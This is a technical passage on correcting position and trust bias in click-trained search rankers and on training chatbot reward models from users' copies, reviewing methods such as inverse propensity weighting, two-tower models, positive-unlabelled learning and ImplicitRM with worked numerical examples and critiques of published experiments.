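Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that no weighting of clicks can generally correct for this. Let p be the chance that a user who sees an item and wants it clicks it, and q the chance that a user who sees it and doesn't want it clicks anyway. Both can vary with position. Then:

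P(click) = e × (p × w + q × (1 − w))

Collecting the terms that contain w gives:

P(click) = α × w + β, where α = e × (p − q) and β = e × q

To find w, subtract β and divide by α. The same calculation for each display gives the affine correction:

corrected value = (click − β) ÷ α

Its average is (α × w + β − β) ÷ α, which is w. If users never click things they don't want, β is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary weighting.

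Suppose A is at the top of the page, where everyone who wants it clicks it, and a fifth of the people who don't want it click it out of trust. Then α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and A gets 300 clicks from people who want it and 140 from people who don't. Inverse propensity weighting would leave the total at 440, because everyone sees A. Under the affine correction, each click counts as (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 1, and each non-click counts as (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or −0.25. The total is 440 − 560 × 0.25, or 300, which is the number of people who want A.

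How much a non-click counts against an item therefore depends on the item's position. If nobody clicks B out of trust, β is zero at B's position, and a non-click doesn't count against B. A non-click on A is stronger evidence against it, because even some people who didn't want A would have clicked it.

Multiplying the clicks by a single number cannot correct them. To turn A's 440 clicks into 300, each would have to count as 0.68. But if 60% of users wanted the top item, it would get 680 clicks, and each would have to count as 0.88 to give 600. The right weight depends on how many users want the item, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

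The same problem would arise if people accepted an assistant's first suggestion because they trusted the assistant. Knowing that everyone had read the suggestion would not correct for those extra acceptances. The developer would also need to know how often people accept suggestions they don't want, and ordinary logs don't record that.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested the correction only with simulated clicks, on the Yahoo data and a similar Microsoft dataset. Simulated users who saw an irrelevant result in first place clicked it 35% of the time in some runs and 65% in others, with lower rates further down. When position bias was mild, the affine correction performed almost as well as a ranker trained on the true relevance labels, while inverse propensity weighting did clearly worse. When position bias was severe, the affine correction was still improving after eight million clicks. It beat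 the other methods in every setting with more than a million clicks, but with few clicks it was no better and sometimes slightly worse.

Vardasbi and colleagues also estimated α and β from the same simulated clicks instead of supplying the true values. The estimates were not very accurate, but the resulting rankers were nearly as good as those trained with the true values. These results support the mathematics and suggest that moderate errors in α and β do little harm. However, the simulated users followed the same formula that the correction assumes, and real users may not.

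## Do the corrections work on real search logs?

Most experiments that support these corrections used simulated clicks. In 2022 researchers released a harder test called Baidu-ULTR, a collection of more than 1.2 billion searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu. It also contains about 7,000 queries for which experts rated results from 0 to 4. A developer can therefore train a ranker on the clicks and test it on the experts' ratings.

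The researchers who released the data tried four corrections, and overall none did significantly better than training on raw clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found problems with that comparison. The inverse propensity weighting had used ready-made figures for users' attention instead of estimates from Baidu's logs. Placeholders made up about a fifth of the documents, and a random order scored higher than every ranker tested. Hager and colleagues cleaned part of the data and repeated the experiment with better rankers.

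### The second test

They first used four methods to estimate how attention changes down the page. Three compared clicks on results that had appeared in more than one position, and the fourth compared results with similar content. The estimates were broadly similar and showed attention falling sharply, so there was a bias to correct.

Hager and colleagues then trained small neural networks on 1.8 million searches. They tested inverse propensity weighting, the joint learning method of Ai and colleagues, and three other corrections. Two-tower models learn one score for a result's relevance and another for its position. Regression EM uses the position-based model to estimate the chance that a user who ignored a result would have wanted it, then trains on that estimate, such as 25%, instead of zero. Pairwise debiasing learns separate weights for clicks and non-clicks at each position.

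The table gives the results for rankers that used the researchers' own language model to represent the text. The ranking score, DCG@10, adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, with less weight for lower positions. The click error is smaller when a model gives a higher probability to what users did.

| Training objective | Correction | Ranking score | Click error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each result alone | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
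| | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| | Regression EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Compare the whole list | None | 7.84 | – |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.89 | – |
| | Joint learning | 7.89 | – |
| Compare pairs of results | None | 8.23 | – |
| | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | – |

Every correction that predicts clicks improved those predictions, but the rankings hardly changed. Only two differences in ranking score were statistically significant: a small gain from joint learning and a loss from weighting results one at a time. When conventional features such as word matches replaced the language model, the two-tower model did significantly worse than no correction. The training objective mattered much more than the correction. Models trained to compare pairs, with no correction, beat every corrected model trained with either of the other two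 objectives.

The corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues used them to train the language model itself, but some made it worse. When the training objective considered the whole list of results together, the uncorrected model scored 8.48, compared with 7.80 for joint learning and 7.45 for inverse propensity weighting. The two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46 when the objective considered each result separately.

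### Why better predictions may not improve a ranking

Correcting for position changes the order of two results only where position has made the worse one look better. Suppose result X gets clicks in 20% of displays in first place and 4% in fifth, result Y gets 10% and 2%, and each appears equally often in both places. A model that ignores position predicts 12% for X and 6% for Y in either place. A model that includes position can predict all four rates correctly, but both models rank X above Y.

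Even a perfect estimate of what users want could score poorly against expert ratings if the experts prefer different results. An expert rates a result without knowing what the user had already read or planned to do next. The experts also rated different documents from those users saw, because the rated documents came from the top 1,000 candidates and Baidu's logs contain only its top ten results. Only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data.

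This difference may explain why BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by how well their words match the query, beat every click-trained ranker, including those that had the BM25 score as an input. BM25 got 9.54 without learning from any clicks. Baidu's top ten results probably all match the query fairly well, so clicks on them show little about how much word matching matters. Among 1,000 candidates, word matching could be one of the best ways to find the good ones.

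De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, compared click-trained rankers with one trained on the expert ratings. On the nDCG scale from 0 to 1, training on raw clicks scored 0.366, the two-tower model, which corrects for position, scored 0.375, and the expert-trained ranker scored 0.539. The correction closed only about 5% of the gap between raw clicks and expert ratings. The comparison favours the expert-trained ranker, which was trained on the same kind of ratings and documents as those in the test. Still, position bias seems to explain only a small part of the difference between Baidu's clicks and expert opinion.

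### Later gains on the same data

Several later methods did improve rankings by correcting for more than position. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, note that people often stop after finding one good result. Among Baidu searches with at least one click, about two-thirds had one click, a third had two, and only 1.2% had more. Users may therefore examine several relevant results and leave most unclicked.

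Yu and colleagues divide each click by two propensities, the chance that the user examined the position and the chance that the query would receive any click. They assume the second is higher when the page contains more relevant results, so clicks from those pages count less, as do the comparisons between those clicks and the results that users ignored.

The position of a click also affects what the ignored results above it mean. Rankers trained only on searches with a single click in first or fourth place did better than those trained on single clicks in second or third place. A phone typically shows three results at once, so someone who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three. But someone who clicks the third may have chosen one of several good results, so the skip-above rule could record preferences they don't have.

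Propensity Ratio Scoring, which gives more weight to ignored results that the user probably saw, did worst. It scored 0.409, compared with 0.495 for raw clicks, although it had done well in simulations and on Gmail. Yu and colleagues suggest that it fails here because Baidu puts its most relevant results at the top, where users are most likely to see them. If so, the fact that a user saw a result and ignored it is poor evidence that the result is irrelevant.

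Other researchers have extended the corrections to the rest of the page. *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the surrounding results. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Mao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) corrects for features such as a result's height on the screen and whether it contains a video. *RewardRank* (2025) learns to predict whether a whole page will get a click.

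| What the method adds | Measure | Comparison without correction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-level propensity | nDCG@10 | 0.495 | 0.502 |
| Surrounding results | nDCG@10 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| Whole-page features | DCG@10 | 6.17 | 6.41 |
| Prediction of clicks on the page | DCG@10 | 8.23 | 8.42 |

The gains range from about 1% to 4%. The query-level method's improvement is statistically significant and came mostly from rare queries. But small differences in set-up can matter more than the new corrections. On nearly the same data, ordinary inverse propensity weighting scored 0.468 in the 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues and 0.493 in their 2025 paper, a gap more than three times the gain from query-level propensities. The whole-page method scored 6.41, which is also below the 6.69 that Hager and colleagues got from a random order, probably because the method used the weak language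 model released with the original data.

### When quality and position cannot be separated

Some logs cannot reveal which results are better, however many clicks they contain. Suppose item A always appears first and gets clicks in 30% of displays, while item B always appears second and gets 12%. Let attention to the first place count as 100%. Then 30% of users want A, but B's clicks fit many explanations:

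| Attention to second place | Share who want B | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | B |
| 40% | 30% | Neither |
| 80% | 15% | A |

Each row predicts B's 12% click rate exactly. A million more displays would make the estimate of that rate more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. This is a failure of identifiability, the requirement that unlimited data of the same kind would single out one answer.

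Swapping A into second place solves the problem. If its click rate falls from 30% to 6%, second place gets 20% as much attention as first place, and only the first row fits.

The swap also moves B to first place, which tests the model's assumption that attention depends only on position. If the assumption holds, B should now get clicks in 60% of displays. If B gets clicks in only 40%, its clicks imply that second place receives 30% of the attention, not 20%, and the model is wrong.

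With more positions, every place must be linked to every other, directly or through a chain of items that have appeared in both. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example in which two items swap between the first two places and two others swap between the third and fourth:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
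| Second ranking | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

These click rates show that 90% of users want A, 80% want B, and twice as many want C as want D. But they don't show how much attention the bottom two places get compared with the top two. If the third place gets as much attention as the first, 40% of users want C. If it gets 42% as much, about 95% do, and C belongs at the top. Displaying C or D in either of the first two places, to enough users to measure its click rate, would show how many users want C.

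*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general rule for when logs can determine relative relevance, assuming clicks depend on attention multiplied by relevance. The rule uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same item has appeared in both positions. The logs can determine relative relevance if and only if the lines connect all the dots into a single network. If the dots form K separate groups, K − 1 well-chosen moves of items between positions are enough to connect them.

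In a simulation with two separate groups, three correction methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance scores correlated with the true ones at only 0.58 to 0.83. After one extra item appeared in both groups, the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1.00.

It isn't clear how far this problem explains the Baidu results. Hager and colleagues think it is an unlikely explanation, because their four estimates of attention agreed. But Baidu did not move results at random, so a result's position may have changed for reasons that also affected its clicks. And in the 2024 tests by Yu and colleagues, the method that ranked best estimated that the tenth place gets 89% as much attention as the first, while two others estimated that attention falls about as steeply as click rates do. Methods can evidently produce similar rankings from the same logs while giving different estimates of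 how much users see.

### Two-tower models

Many companies use two-tower models because they are simple and can handle large amounts of data. One neural network, or tower, scores relevance from the query and the document. The other scores the position, and sometimes the device or the type of content. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a chance of a click:

P(click) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(relevance score + position score)))

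After training, the search engine uses only the relevance tower, so what the other tower has learned about position should no longer affect the ranking.

This model has the same identifiability problem. If an item appears only in second place, adding one to that place's score and subtracting one from the item's score leaves the prediction unchanged. However, *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar documents can sometimes replace exact swaps. The relevance tower gives similar documents similar scores, so two nearly identical recipes in first and fifth place can reveal the effect of position almost as well as one recipe shown in both places. This works less well when the model uses many features, because fewer documents are then alike, or when small differences between documents can change the score a lot.

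Earlier experiments suggested that two-tower models get worse as the logging policy, the system that chose what users saw, gets better. The usual explanation was that a good search engine puts relevant results at the top, so the position tower captures the effect of their relevance. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke argue that this explanation is incomplete because, with unlimited data, the quality of the logging policy makes no difference if the model can represent users' behaviour correctly and its scores can be identified from the data.

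The proof depends on how training balances errors. Training adjusts the model's scores until its prediction errors average to zero for each item and each position, with more weight on the combinations that users saw most often. These weights don't matter if the model can match the true click rates, because every error can then reach zero. Otherwise, reducing some errors increases others, and the logging policy determines which errors count most.

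For example, suppose two news articles look identical to the ranker, but one is fresh and the other is old. The search engine knows which is which. Sixty per cent of users want the fresh article and 20% want the old one, and everyone looks at both. There is no position bias, but the ranker can explain a difference in clicks only by position:

| Fresh article comes first | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Apparent attention to second place |
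|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 75% of the time | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Always | 60% | 20% | 33% |

The better the search engine is at putting the fresh article first, the more position bias the ranker estimates, even though there is none, and so it overcorrects. If 30% of users want a page and click it in second place, the estimate in the last row would make it appear that 90% want it.

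This kind of error affected the earlier experiments too. Researchers had simulated a strong search engine by sorting results by expert ratings, which the two-tower model could not fully predict from the features it had. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke sorted the results with a trained ranker instead, the decline was much smaller.

The proposed remedy is to weight every display, clicked or not, by the inverse of the chance that the logging policy put that item in that position. This propensity describes the system's behaviour, whereas the propensities in ordinary position correction describe the user's attention. If the fresh article comes first on 750 of 1,000 pages, each of those displays gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.75, and each of the old article's 250 displays in first place gets 1 ÷ 0.25, so both articles count equally there. Weighting the second-place displays in the same way gives both positions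 a 40% click rate, which removes the false position bias.

The weights cannot help if the fresh article always comes first, because the log then has no displays of the old article in first place to weight. They also don't give the ranker information about which article is fresh. In simulations where rankings varied, weighting made the estimates almost independent of the logging policy, but some error remained because the model was still wrong.

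On Baidu's data, the evidence that a good logging policy harms these models is mixed. De Haan and Hager found that two earlier remedies slightly lowered the two-tower model's score. In 2025 tests, Yu and colleagues found small gains from similar remedies, though they applied them to joint learning. Neither paper tested the new weighting.

### Behaviour that weighting cannot correct

Even with perfect knowledge of attention, some kinds of behaviour have no unbiased correction of the usual sort. Oosterhuis considers any method that turns each click into one number, f₁, and each non-click into another, f₀, then averages them. The numbers can depend on how the system displayed the item, but not on how good the item is. The average estimate is:

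P(click) × f₁ + (1 − P(click)) × f₀ = f₀ + P(click) × (f₁ − f₀)

The affine correction recovers the share of users who want an item, whatever that share is, only if the chance of a click rises linearly with it. Position bias and trust bias both fit this pattern, so the correction works for them.

The corrections do not fit a choice between alternatives. Suppose a user examines every item and picks one, with each item's chance of being picked proportional to its relevance. Against a competitor with a relevance of 0.3, items with relevance 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would be chosen 50%, 67% and 75% of the time. A linear correction that correctly estimates the relevance of the first two would estimate the third at 0.75 instead of 0.9. These estimates still rank the items correctly, but the errors can change the ranking when items face different competitors.

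Someone choosing one of several drafts from an assistant probably behaves more like this than like a person who judges each draft separately. A developer can still learn from such choices by modelling the comparison directly, as the pairwise film model did. Oosterhuis's proof rules out only averages of individually corrected clicks. Click models avoid this limit, but they have no general guarantee of finding the right answer.

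Query-level propensities may also violate the requirement that f₁ and f₀ not depend on the item's own quality. A relevant result makes its query more likely to receive a click, so the correct weight depends partly on the relevance the developer is trying to estimate. The gains on Baidu's data are evidence that these weights help, but not that they remove the bias.

Pairwise debiasing has a more basic flaw. It assumes that, at each position, the chance of a click is a fixed multiple of the chance that the user wants the item, and the chance of a non-click is a fixed multiple of the chance that they don't. Suppose 20% of users look at a position, and those who look click if they want the item. If 60% of users want it, 88% won't click, which is 2.2 times the 40% who don't want it. If only 20% want it, 96% won't click, which is 1.2 times the 80% who don't want it. Oosterhuis proves that both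 multiples can stay fixed for items of different quality only if there is no bias at all.

### The case for the corrections

Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply to one dataset and do not refute the theory. The conditions also differed from those in the live test by Joachims and colleagues, who measured attention by moving results at random and used searchers' clicks to judge which ranker was better. The Baidu data include no randomly moved results, and researchers cannot use the data to test a new ranking on the people who made the searches.

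Controlled randomisation would address several of the failures. It connects the positions, weakens the link between position and quality, and gives the developer known placement probabilities to use as weights. It also exposes wrong assumptions, as in the check on item B. Some users get worse results, but Chen and colleagues show how to limit this by moving only the items needed to connect the network and choosing ones that get enough clicks to measure.

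Better models of behaviour can help with the rest, as the gains from query-level and whole-page corrections suggest. Leaving out an important influence on attention makes a model wrong, but each influence added makes identification harder, and with too many the data may not be enough to determine the model. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device give 30 combinations, and the logs have to connect all of them. In a real search dataset called TianGong-ST, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of position and result type, which formed 2,900 separate groups.

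A model could at least show where its estimates are uncertain. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) estimates a range of plausible values, instead of a single number, for the attention each position gets and the relevance of each item. In the paper's experiments, the ranges reflected uncertainty about items the model had not seen. The ranges are only a rough guide, because in theory the training method favours shrinking every range to a single point, even when many values fit the clicks equally well.

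## Can a reward model be trained when silence has no fixed meaning?

Corrections for search logs rely on items that compete in a list and move between positions. A chatbot usually displays one answer, which leaves no position to randomise. It also writes a new answer for almost every request, so the same one rarely appears in the log twice. For a good answer to end up in the log with a copy beside it, three things have to happen, and each has its own propensity:

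| Propensity | What it depends on | Can the developer know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model produces the answer | The model and its settings | Yes, if the system logs it |
| Chance that the user examines the answer | Its length, the screen, the user's attention | Partly, from scrolling and display times |
| Chance that a satisfied user reacts | The request, the answer, the available buttons | Not from copies alone |

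The chance of producing an answer determines which answers are in the log. The other two determine what a missing copy means.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) argued that companies were wasting logs of user interactions by using them only to evaluate systems. They suggested treating an output that a user copies or shares unchanged as a positive example, but warned that the signal might be noisy. In one case, feedback on translations at a shopping site was so noisy that a system could learn nothing from it.

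### Reweighting an older model's answers

Logs come from whichever version of the assistant was running at the time. To estimate how a new version would perform, a developer can weight each logged answer by the new model's chance of producing it divided by the old model's chance. This is also inverse propensity weighting, but here the propensity describes the model instead of the user.

Suppose the old model gives answer A to a question 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the new model gives each half the time. Users copy A in 10% of displays and B in 30%. In 1,000 displays, users of the old model copy A 80 times and B 60 times. Each copy of A counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and each copy of B as 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. The weighted total is 200 per 1,000 displays, which correctly predicts a 20% copy rate for the new model.

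This works for two short answers but not for long ones. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is also a product. If the new model is 2% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 500-token answer, the weight is 1.02 to the power of 500, or about 20,000. If it is 2% less likely to choose each token, the weight is about 1 in 24,000.

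Because the weights average one, answers with a weight of 20,000 can make up at most one in 20,000 of the old model's answers. A log of 1,000 answers will probably contain none of them. If it does contain one and the user copied it, that copy will outweigh everything else in the log.

In most answers some ratios are above one and others below, so they partly cancel. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the variance of the weights when the ratios are independent:

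variance = (1 + δ)^H − 1

Here H is the number of tokens and δ is the variance of each token's ratio. If every ratio is equally likely to be 1.02 or 0.98, the variance after 500 tokens is 0.22, which is harmless. With ratios of 1.1 or 0.9 instead, the variance is about 144, and 10,000 logged answers give roughly the precision of 70 unweighted ones. Whole-answer weights can therefore work when two versions are nearly identical, but they fail quickly as the versions diverge or the answers get longer.

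Even two copies of the same model can calculate slightly different token probabilities, because developers often generate answers with one program and train with another, as Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. They note that the weights can span several orders of magnitude in long tasks.

The usual remedies reduce the variance but add some bias. *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (2017), an early attempt to learn from the phrases that writers accepted, caps the weights. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.02 in the example above. But it would also be 1.02 for a 50-token answer, whose true weight is 2.7. *VESPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for this bias. A third approach weights each token by its own ratio and ignores how likely the new model was to write the words before it.

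For each token, Zhang and colleagues instead multiply only the ratios up to that token. This reduces variance without adding bias, but in the example the 500th token still gets a weight of 20,000. In practice they limit these weights too, with looser limits for later tokens.

Weighting cannot help with answers that the old model never gave. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that companies often display only the output to which the model gives the highest probability, so every alternative has a propensity of zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000^100 possible outputs of 100 tokens, and a log can contain almost none of them. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by choosing among prompts for a fixed model and by treating a click on one sentence as evidence about similar sentences. It reports a fivefold improvement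 in performance on a benchmark that simulates personalised film descriptions.

A reward model also uses similarities between answers. It learns from the log which kinds of answer get copied, then scores the new model's answers directly, so the developer can avoid whole-answer weights. Its scores are less reliable for answers unlike any in the log. The developer must still decide how to label an answer that nobody copied.

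### Learning without negative examples

Positive-unlabelled learning deals with this kind of data. A medical database, for example, may list the patients who have received a diagnosis, but some of the others have the disease too. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, give the example of a survey about illegal drugs, in which people who deny using them may or may not be telling the truth. The basic formula has the same form as the one for clicks:

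s(x) = e(x) × y(x)

For a chatbot, x is a prompt and its answer, s is the copy rate, and y is the share of users who are satisfied with the answer or would be if they read it. The variable e is the chance that such a user copies the answer, which combines the chance that they examine it and the chance that they react to it.

Much of the field assumes that e, the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer, is the same for every positive example. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of these methods, calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption. Under this assumption, dividing the copy rate by e gives the share of users who are satisfied. If a quarter of satisfied users copy, an answer with a 20% copy rate satisfies 80% of users, and one with a 10% rate satisfies 40%. A developer who doesn't know e can still rank the two answers correctly.

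However, copy rates alone don't reveal e. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that labels could be missing because there are few positives or because few positives get labelled. One solution is to assume that some kind of answer satisfies everybody, so its copy rate equals e. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this assumption "local certainty" and also mentions labelling a small random sample, which is more direct.

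A constant e is unlikely in chat, since people copy facts into their notes more readily than they copy conversation. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) tests statistically whether e is constant by comparing the real labels with artificial ones that satisfy this assumption. Other methods let e vary. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) estimates e and y together, and reports results on 20 datasets that match or beat those of earlier methods.

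Like the chance of examination in search, e must not be zero for any kind of good answer. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) calls this condition "positivity".

### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM applies these ideas to reward models. Wang and colleagues, who work mainly at the social media company Xiaohongshu and at Chinese universities, treat a copy as the product of preference and action. They call a user "active" if the user would copy a satisfactory answer, which gives four groups:

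| Group | Satisfied | Active | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Two small neural networks estimate the chance that the user is satisfied, p, and the chance that the user is active, a. Both receive the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer from a language model that stays fixed during training. A copy puts the user in the positive and active group. Otherwise, Bayes' rule divides the probability among the other three:

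P(positive and passive, if not copied) = p × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − p × a)

P(negative and active, if not copied) = (1 − p) × a ÷ (1 − p × a)

P(negative and passive, if not copied) = (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − p × a)

Suppose the networks estimate that p is 0.6 and a is 0.5. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the three probabilities are about 43%, 29% and 29%, so the user is about 43% likely to be satisfied and 29% likely to be active.

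These probabilities become the targets for training. Let q be the chance that the user is satisfied and r the chance that the user is active, given what the user did. Both are 1 for a copied answer. The losses, which training tries to reduce, are:

preference loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

action loss = −r × log(a) − (1 − r) × log(1 − a)

For each batch of examples, the algorithm calculates q and r from the current estimates, holds them fixed while it adjusts both networks, then recalculates them. After training, the preference network serves as the reward model. Naive training instead sets q to 0 for every uncopied answer, much as Meta did for messages without a heart.

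Regression EM, one of the corrections in the Baidu tests, also replaces zeros with estimated probabilities. But it estimates attention only from a result's position and relevance from the content, while ImplicitRM makes both estimates from the same text.

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true opinions. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, so it doesn't show that the algorithm can find them. A developer who had the correct probabilities could already work out how many users were satisfied, by adding together the users who copied and those in the positive and passive group.

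### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets in which answers already have ratings. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
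| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM without positive and passive users | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM with the action network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though some competing methods had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. It also beat naive training when five other language models supplied the text summaries. With the largest of these, Qwen3-32B, its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.806, compared with 0.613 for naive training.

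Plain inverse propensity weighting did worse than naive training on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods are designed for explicit ratings, which include negative ones, so they had to adapt the methods by counting silence as negative. Satisfied users who didn't copy a response therefore still count as negative, even when the copies are weighted.

The two reduced versions of ImplicitRM are ablations, which each leave out part of the method to test how much that part contributes. One assumes that every satisfied user copies the answer, so q is 0 for every uncopied answer. According to the published formulas, this makes its preference loss identical to that of naive training, yet it scored about three times as high as naive training on UltraFeedback.

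The paper's table appears to reverse the labels that its text gives the two ablations, but both ablations scored far above naive training on every dataset. Some difference in settings or implementation must therefore account for much of ImplicitRM's apparent advantage.

### Simulated users

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues split existing ratings at the median into two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, rather than observing whether real users copied anything. The ratings measured helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality as judged by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and the severity of possible harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

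The simulation made users active for every satisfactory answer and for half of the unsatisfactory ones. It then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of the satisfactory answers were marked as copied. Every satisfactory answer was therefore equally likely to be marked as copied, whether it stated a fact or continued a conversation, which is the "selected completely at random" assumption that the method was designed to avoid. By this description, the data contained no differences that mattered in how readily people react, so the experiments can't show that ImplicitRM handles such differences.

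It also makes the R² figures hard to interpret. Suppose half of all answers are satisfactory and users copy half of those. A naive model that identified every satisfactory answer would predict a 50% chance of a copy for those and 0% for the rest. It would rank every satisfactory answer above every unsatisfactory one, but its R² would be only 0.5 because its predictions for the satisfactory answers are too low. If users copied only 10% of satisfactory answers, its R² would fall to −0.62.

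On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over naive training shrank from about 0.65 when users copied 10% of satisfactory answers to 0.10 when they copied 90%. Much of the lead may therefore come from correcting the overall level of the scores rather than the order of the answers.

The researchers also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, where order matters more. They trained two assistants on PKU-SafeRLHF and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether their replies to harmful requests were safe. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, the share of safe replies was:

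| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Best competing method | 90.6% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

This is some evidence that ImplicitRM also ranks answers better. However, the judge counted every refusal as safe, and the researchers did not report whether the assistants remained useful for ordinary requests. The simulated users also copied only answers that the dataset rated as less harmful, which real users are unlikely to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware is more likely to copy the code than the refusal, so training on real users' copying could teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers.

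Even choosing a method's settings is harder with real logs. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that to choose settings, many algorithms in this field depend on known negative examples, which a developer who has only copied responses doesn't have.

### Can the method tell liking from copying?

Suppose users copy an answer in 20% of displays. Several explanations fit equally well:

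| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who copy | Silent users who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 25% | 75% |

This is the same failure of identifiability that affects search logs, but swapping positions can't solve it here.

ImplicitRM's training can settle on any of these rows because it computes its preference targets from its current estimates. If it estimates that 40% of users like the response and 50% of those users copy it, the target is 1 for the 20% of users who copy and 0.25 for the 80% who don't, which averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If the estimates are 80% and 25%, the target for users who don't copy is 0.75, and the average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. In both cases the average target equals the current estimate of how many users like the response, so training leaves that estimate unchanged.

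The two factors can also be swapped without changing the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed log, because the chance of a copy is p × a. If an answer satisfies 80% of users and a quarter of those copy it, the copy rate is 20%. The rate is the same if the answer satisfies 25% of users and four-fifths of those copy it, so the log can't be used to tell the two cases apart. ImplicitRM's two networks have the same structure, input and learning rate, and swapping them turns each loss into the other, so only their names identify one as preference and the other as action.

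If both networks started with the same values, they would receive the same updates and stay identical. Each estimate would then move towards the square root of the copy rate, or about 45% when the copy rate is 20%. In practice the networks start from different random values, but those values are unrelated to what users want.

Taking the square root of a model's predictions could even produce a good R². In the example where users copied half of the satisfactory answers, this would raise the perfect naive model's prediction for each satisfactory answer from 50% to 71%. Its R² would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, although the model had learned nothing about the difference between liking and copying. A better R² is therefore not evidence that the method has separated the two.

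Stronger assumptions can make it possible to separate the two factors. Furmańczyk and colleagues write that identifying them is "clearly impossible in general". They prove that it is possible if each factor is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the example's features, although this doesn't determine which factor is which. As the features vary, the product of two such functions has a shape that no other pair can produce. To tell the two apart, the researchers assume that one has larger weights in total than the other.

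ImplicitRM's networks are more flexible than these curves, so the proof doesn't cover them. A flexible network can fit a difference in copying as easily as a difference in satisfaction.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) restricts how examples can acquire labels. A developer could do something similar for chat by assuming that a satisfied user's chance of copying an answer depends on the request but not on the answer itself.

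### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Under that assumption, copy rates rank answers to the same prompt correctly, even if the developer never learns how many satisfied users copy. Let e be that unknown share:

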